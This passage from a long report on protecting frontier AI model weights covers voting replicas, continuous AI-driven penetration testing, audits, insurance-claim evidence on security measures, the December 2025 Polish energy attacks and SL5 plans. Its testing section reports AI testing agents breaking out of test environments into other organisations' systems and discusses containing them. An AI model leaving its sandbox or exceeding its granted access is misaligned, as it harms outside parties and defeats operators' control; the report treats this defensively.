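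Storage machines must then require proof of the vote. If they accept an instruction from any single replica, the intruder needs to compromise only one. A signature that several replicas have to help produce would solve this. The replicas also need separate administrators, or an intruder with one stolen account will control them all.

An authorisation service would be harder to restore than Spire. If too many of Spire's replicas lose their records, it can poll the equipment to find out which breakers are open. An authorisation service can't rebuild its list of permissions from the machines, so the developer needs protected backups as well.

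Voting prevents a compromised replica from changing the group's answer, but it does not keep model weights secret. The intruder can still read whatever that replica holds, so six replicas would give a thief six places to steal the weights. Running several copies of a large model would also multiply the computation required, and uncompromised copies might disagree because of rounding.

*Toward Intrusion Tolerance as a Service* (Khan and Babay, 2021) addresses part of this problem for grid operators who want to place some replicas in outside data centres. According to JHU DSN, the outside replicas in the resulting design help agree on the order of updates but hold only encrypted data. The operator's own replicas still work with readable data, so an intruder there can copy it, just as an intruder on a serving machine can copy the weights.

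Few organisations use voting replicas like these. Khan and Babay, in *Making Intrusion Tolerance Accessible*, attribute this to the cost of extra infrastructure and the expertise needed to run it. An AI developer can afford six small servers, so the shortage of engineers who understand the protocols is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Continuous testing with AI

Testers learn little from a yearly exercise on a cluster whose settings change every day. If a safeguard breaks at a random time and testers check it every 90 days, it will have been broken for an average of 45 days when they find out. With a daily check, the average is half a day. CISA recommends continual testing on live systems, and AI agents make this much cheaper. The agents could repeat all four exercises after each change to the network. OpenAI is developing continuous testing with its own models.

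Repeating a fixed set of attacks shows when an old safeguard stops working, but defenders can become too used to those attacks. The federal agency's staff had learned to catch their internal red teams' methods, but CISA used different tools and got past nearly all their detection rules. AI testers should also vary their tools and routes. People should still run some exercises, because a model that both attacks the cluster and monitors it may miss the same weakness in both roles.

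The testing agents can themselves be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The developer should keep the agent inside the cluster with equipment it cannot reconfigure, because a written instruction is not enough. The developer should also give the agent credentials that expire after each run and use dummy weights in place of real ones. Someone on duty needs a way to stop the agent that does not rely on the systems under attack.

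Frequent tests can also help an intruder go unnoticed, because staff may assume that any odd event is part of a test. The trusted agents need a protected record of everything the testers did, so that they can check an event within minutes. Until they confirm that the event was part of a test, defenders should treat it as a real attack.

### The limits of a passed test

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest chance of success per attempt, *p*, that is consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For ten failed attempts, *p* is 26 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts, and they have to be different enough to count as independent, because running one script 300 times mostly shows that this particular script fails.

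The calculation applies only to attackers like the testers. CISA's teams worked for months and Sandia's for days, whereas attackers in RAND's highest class can work for years. A developer that passes has grounds for confidence against criminals, but much weaker grounds against a state that may use unknown flaws, bribery or altered hardware. A failed test is more conclusive, because a single successful copy of the dummy weights proves that a route exists, regardless of who found it.

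### Independent audit

A developer chooses its own tests and can ignore the results. At the organisation in CISA's November 2024 report, the security team had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers accepted the risk. After an outside researcher exploited the flaw, the team installed a protective filter but set it to observe attacks rather than block them. Nobody properly checked whether the fix worked. An auditor could have asked for proof that somebody had repeated the attack and failed.

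Six US companies are about to appoint such auditors. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist.

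Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the commitment has no legal force. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, which will make the results hard to compare. The commitment's published terms focus on what models can do and on keeping them out of systems they should not enter. An auditor could meet those terms without testing whether an outsider can steal the weights, so a developer that wants this test should write it into the contract.

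Gekker and colleagues consulted experts on AI security priorities. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both services. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

An auditor that the developer pays and can replace may hesitate to report a failure. It would help if the auditor reported directly to the board committee, chose the dates and routes of some trial transfers without warning the security team, and saw the testers' raw records. The developer could then publish how many exercises it ran, how many reached their goal and how long detection took, without revealing the routes.

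## Deciding which measures to build first

Tests show a developer which of its existing layers fail, but not which new layer to pay for next. The most direct evidence for that choice comes from studies that compare how often organisations with and without a given measure come to harm.

### What insurance claims show

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. A study qualified if it covered real organisations facing real attackers and related their security measures to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. The studies differed too much to average their results, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that ranked near the top in one study after another.

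One measure to consider building first is reducing the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Engineers do this by "hardening" systems, for instance by closing unused connections and removing unneeded programs. Another is installing security updates quickly. In data from the insurer Coalition, a company with one unrepaired critical flaw was 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and a company using software that its maker no longer supported was 3.69 times as likely.

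The insurance broker Marsh asked companies about 11 measures and compared the answers with their claims. Woods and Seymour report these results:

| Measure | Factor by which claims were less likely |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

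In these figures, companies with a measure make fewer claims, but the measure may not be the reason, because careful organisations adopt many measures at once. Suppose 500 careful companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim and 500 careless ones each have a 4 per cent chance. A new product does nothing, but 90 per cent of the careful companies buy it and only 30 per cent of the careless ones do. Buyers will then have a claim rate of 1.75 per cent and non-buyers one of 3.6 per cent, so a useless product appears to halve the risk. The last three factors in the table are smaller than that, so differences in care between companies could explain them. Those differences are much less likely to explain the factor for hardening.

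The studies show signs of this problem. Companies with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69 per cent did, against 81 per cent of the others), although a login check does not help a company restore its files. The bias can also make security look less effective than it is. Banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals prefer to attack banks. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a study of how to measure cyber risk, that simple statistics on security and harm can be spurious for such reasons.

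Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, and insurers and security companies produced most of the evidence they reviewed, often without publishing their full methods. These interests are less of a concern for the two leading measures, because a company's own staff can carry them out with free guidance, so nobody profits much from recommending them. A more serious limitation is that insurers collect much of their data by scanning companies from the internet. They learn a lot about open connections and old software but very little about how a network is divided inside.

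### Two verdicts on multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It came last among Marsh's 11 measures, yet Microsoft found that it cut the risk to an account by 99.22 per cent.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample and decided which accounts attackers had taken over. The researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate the totals. They estimated that attackers took over 0.0079 per cent of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071 per cent of those without it.

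Careful organisations could account for part of that gap too. Another test in the same study is more convincing. The researchers found 7,861 protected accounts where an attacker had the correct password and tried to use it, and the second check stopped 98.6 per cent of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, and a dedicated app failed in just under 1 per cent. Microsoft was studying its own product, and its reviewers could count only the break-ins they recognised, but these biases are very unlikely to be large enough to overturn the result.

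Both verdicts can be true, because a company is in trouble if any one of its accounts is breached. If an attacker has 50 employees' passwords and each attempt has a 1.44 per cent chance of passing the second check, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 per cent. Companies also tend to leave some accounts without a second check. Woods and Seymour suggest this as one reason for Marsh's low figure, and add that Marsh's large clients may face more capable attackers.

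### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-response team, describes what protected these sites and what did not.

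Each farm had a single device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Many farms had divided their networks, but the same device enforced the divisions, so attackers with administrator rights on it could get past both the firewall and the divisions. Behind it they found equipment that still had the manufacturer's default passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware into some controllers, deleted files from others, and changed the addresses of communication devices so that nobody could reach them. Some of the controllers could have checked the firmware's signature, but no one had turned that feature on.

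The farms kept generating electricity, though the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. The attack also provides something close to a controlled comparison between default and changed passwords. Where a site's operating computer had its own password instead of the default, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and did no damage to that computer.

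The large heat plant had also left remote-access accounts without a second check. Intruders had stolen its password database in July, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group came back in December. In the December attack, the intruders sent a wiper, a program that destroys files, to machines across the network. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but another layer of defence stopped it. Security software on each machine was monitoring decoy files and halted the wiper when their contents began to change. By then, the wiper had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again that day with a modified version, which also failed.

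That layer worked only where the software was running. The attackers also used a server's remote console to start the server from a different operating system, then overwrote its disks with random data.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described an attack on a second heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. They got in through a private section of a mobile network that was configured to let any device on it contact any other. Operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heating on. The Record reports that the operators first blamed a contractor's mistake, and that the main attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service.

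### How far this carries over to AI

The Polish case shows that a state will use a default password if it finds one. CISA's red teams also advanced mostly by using credentials that staff had left unsecured. An AI developer therefore needs the basic measures against every class of attacker.

The basics may still not be enough. Most of the outcome data concern criminals, who can move on to an easier victim, whereas a state that wants one particular model will keep trying. Measures also tend to work less well against attackers who choose their target. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study in which login challenges stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing but only 76 per cent of targeted attacks.

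Insurance claims are also a poor measure of theft. A company notices when criminals lock its files, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and an undiscovered theft produces no claim. No such statistics exist for a cap on outgoing data or a weight enclave, so the case for these measures rests on arithmetic, tests and expert judgement.

### The price of patching in a hurry

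Most of the evidence for fast updates comes from years with far fewer updates. Microsoft's security release of November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of this year's rise in published flaws to AI.

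KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* dates a series of outages to 11–17 November. The outages raised the question of whether organisations were installing fixes faster than they could test them.

| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and meetings failed for more than a day | A hidden defect in a network fix, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
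| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US stopped for over four hours | A new router flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug |
| Apple | Several online services failed | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | A classified network went down | A software patch, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner and the former White House adviser Anne Neuberger both suspect rushed patching. However, officials have linked only the NSA's outage to a patch, and the FAA's involved cabling. The episode is good evidence that changes to large systems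 can be very expensive, but weaker evidence that security fixes caused most of the damage.

A developer can avoid much of this burden by not treating every fix as urgent. Woods and Seymour cite research that attackers exploit only about 5 per cent of known flaws. If that share still held, attackers would exploit about 62 of Microsoft's 1,235 flaws, roughly as many as the whole release covered a year earlier. AI may well raise the share by making attacks easier to write. Even so, developers should start with flaws that attackers already exploit, which CISA lists in a public catalogue, on machines that outsiders can reach.

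Other fixes can wait a day while engineers test them on a few machines. A bad update that stops 20,000 accelerators for a day wastes about $1.44 million of computing, compared with $14,400 if it stops only a trial group of 200. Hardening also helps, because engineers don't have to patch programs they have removed.

### What experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues published an expert ranking of AI security projects in July 2026. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of each project, and seven others scored the effort. The researchers then calculated:

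Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teams | 18.00 | 1.27 |
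| Incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The experts ranked projects in the last column for the whole field, so a developer should not treat it as a list of what to buy. The formula gives a project a lower score if many people are already working on it, which makes sense for someone deciding what to fund. But a company that wants to buy confidential computing benefits from other people's work on it.

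Small differences in importance also mean little. The researchers converted scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert changing a score from 4 to 5 raises the average by at least 6 points, which is more than the gap between the first and third rows.

RAND had a similar difficulty in 2024. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones contribute most to security. They agreed overwhelmingly only that modern, well-run basic infrastructure is important and that confidential computing is the next strategic step for protecting weights.

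The table below compares the main measures. The lead times, except in the last row, are rough estimates for a competent team starting from scratch.

| Measure | Evidence that it works | Main cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication everywhere | Strong for accounts, weaker for whole companies | Small delays at login | Weeks |
| Hardening | Strongest link with fewer claims | Staff time, some lost convenience | Months |
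| Fast updates | Consistent across several studies | Staff time, occasional outages | Weeks, then permanent work |
| Internal monitoring and decoys | Moderate link with fewer claims, and the Polish heat plant | Analysts | Months |
| Few copies of the weights, few people with access | Expert judgement | Slower research | Months |
| Cap on outgoing data | Arithmetic and small tests | Low for an enclave, high for a public service | Months |
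| Confidential computing | Laboratory tests, including successful physical attacks | Roughly 10 to 20 per cent more delay | Months, with gaps until chips improve |
| SL5 buildings, chips and vetted staff | Expert judgement | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Years |

### An order of work for a small company

A company with 30 employees and rented servers mostly faces criminals and opportunists. RAND advises organisations at this stage to rely on established products and cloud providers, since home-made security tools are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. A sensible order is:

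1. List everything that outsiders can reach, switch off what nobody needs, and replace default passwords.
2. Require multi-factor authentication on every account that people use, including old remote-access accounts and those of contractors.
3. Turn on automatic updates, and replace software that its maker no longer supports.
4. Move all copies of the weights into one encrypted store, and delete those on laptops.
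5. Keep an offline backup and a one-page plan for the day of an attack.
6. Pay an outside tester to start from an employee's laptop and try to reach the weights.

The first three steps have the best evidence and cost little, so they come before anything specific to AI. A company that only runs a model whose weights are already public can skip the fourth and spend the time protecting its customers' data. None of these steps will stop a determined state, and a company this size should not spend money trying.

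### An order of work for a frontier developer

A developer of leading models has to do the same things across thousands of machines, and the hard part is covering all of them. RAND's main advice for SL2 is to leave no blind spots. At SL3, the emphasis moves to aggressively shrinking the attack surface, letting fewer people read the weights, and giving everyone else an interface through which they can use a model but not copy it. A cap on the enclave's outgoing data also belongs in this first group. RAND does not list hardware limits on output until SL4, but a cap is quick to build and still works after other layers have failed.

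RAND generally recommends finishing one level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for organisations that need several levels within a few years, which should start the slowest work of the higher levels in parallel. Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first draft of their SL5 standard to that slow work:

| Slow item | What the draft asks for | Why it takes years |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Government-style secure rooms, with shielding against stray signals and double-door entrances | Developers have to plan them before construction |
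| Accelerators | Memory that the host cannot read, built-in identity and tamper protection | Manufacturers settle a chip's architecture long before they sell it |
| Staff | Five tiers of vetting, with interviews of candidates and referees for the top two | The developer needs investigators, legal advice and continuing checks |

Their task force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The schedule is already tight. Gekker and colleagues report estimates that work on tamper resistance against states, if it starts in January 2027, would finish between July 2028 and January 2031.

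In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. He would start with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training.

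### Where developers say they stand

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most such commitments remain voluntary. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning to reach only SL2, a level not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also criticises OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both criticisms concern documents from 2025, and a company may do more than it has promised.

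Anthropic's protections, which by its own account in February 2026 do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, fall short of SL3 on that point.

### Can a company withstand a top-priority state operation?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The dispute is therefore mainly about isolated systems. Money spent on SL5 is largely wasted if RAND's most pessimistic experts are right that nothing can seriously hinder such a state, or if its most optimistic experts are right that SL3 already stops it.

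The best argument for spending money on defence against leading states is that the defence does not have to be perfect to help. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If only a top-priority operation would succeed against a developer, the state has to choose between that developer and other important targets. This argument is weaker for a developer whose model can automate AI research, because a state might make that model one of its top priorities.

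No past attack settles which measures to build first. States have broken in through simple weaknesses, but they would try those first even if they had better methods, so these cases do not show how well a strong system would resist them.

### Is private vetting enough?

Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether that is strong enough. A company can interview a candidate's referees but has no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent because US rules already provide for screening its staff.

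The experts in the July ranking disagreed more about government background checks than about most of the leading projects. An employee who passes these checks can still take secrets. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied NSA documents. Better vetting reduces the number of corrupt employees, but it does not replace two-person approval.

### Is the loss of research speed acceptable?

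The measures that reduced productivity the most were the most controversial among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only the low tens of people have access, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly over limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

Suppose strict isolation slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If the developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out that lead, isolation is worth the delay only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. A company that thinks the risk is smaller than that has a commercial reason to refuse isolation.

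The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which is one of two reasons Nevo gives for why the market will not produce enough security. The other is that a company that accepts the delay alone falls behind its competitors. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would remove most of that disadvantage within one country, but would not help against rivals abroad.

Nevo and the SL5 task force both favour building the secure facilities now and moving a model into them only when it is valuable or dangerous enough. This postpones most of the slowdown. But a model may spend months on an ordinary network before anyone decides to move it, and the move will not secure any copies stolen during that time.
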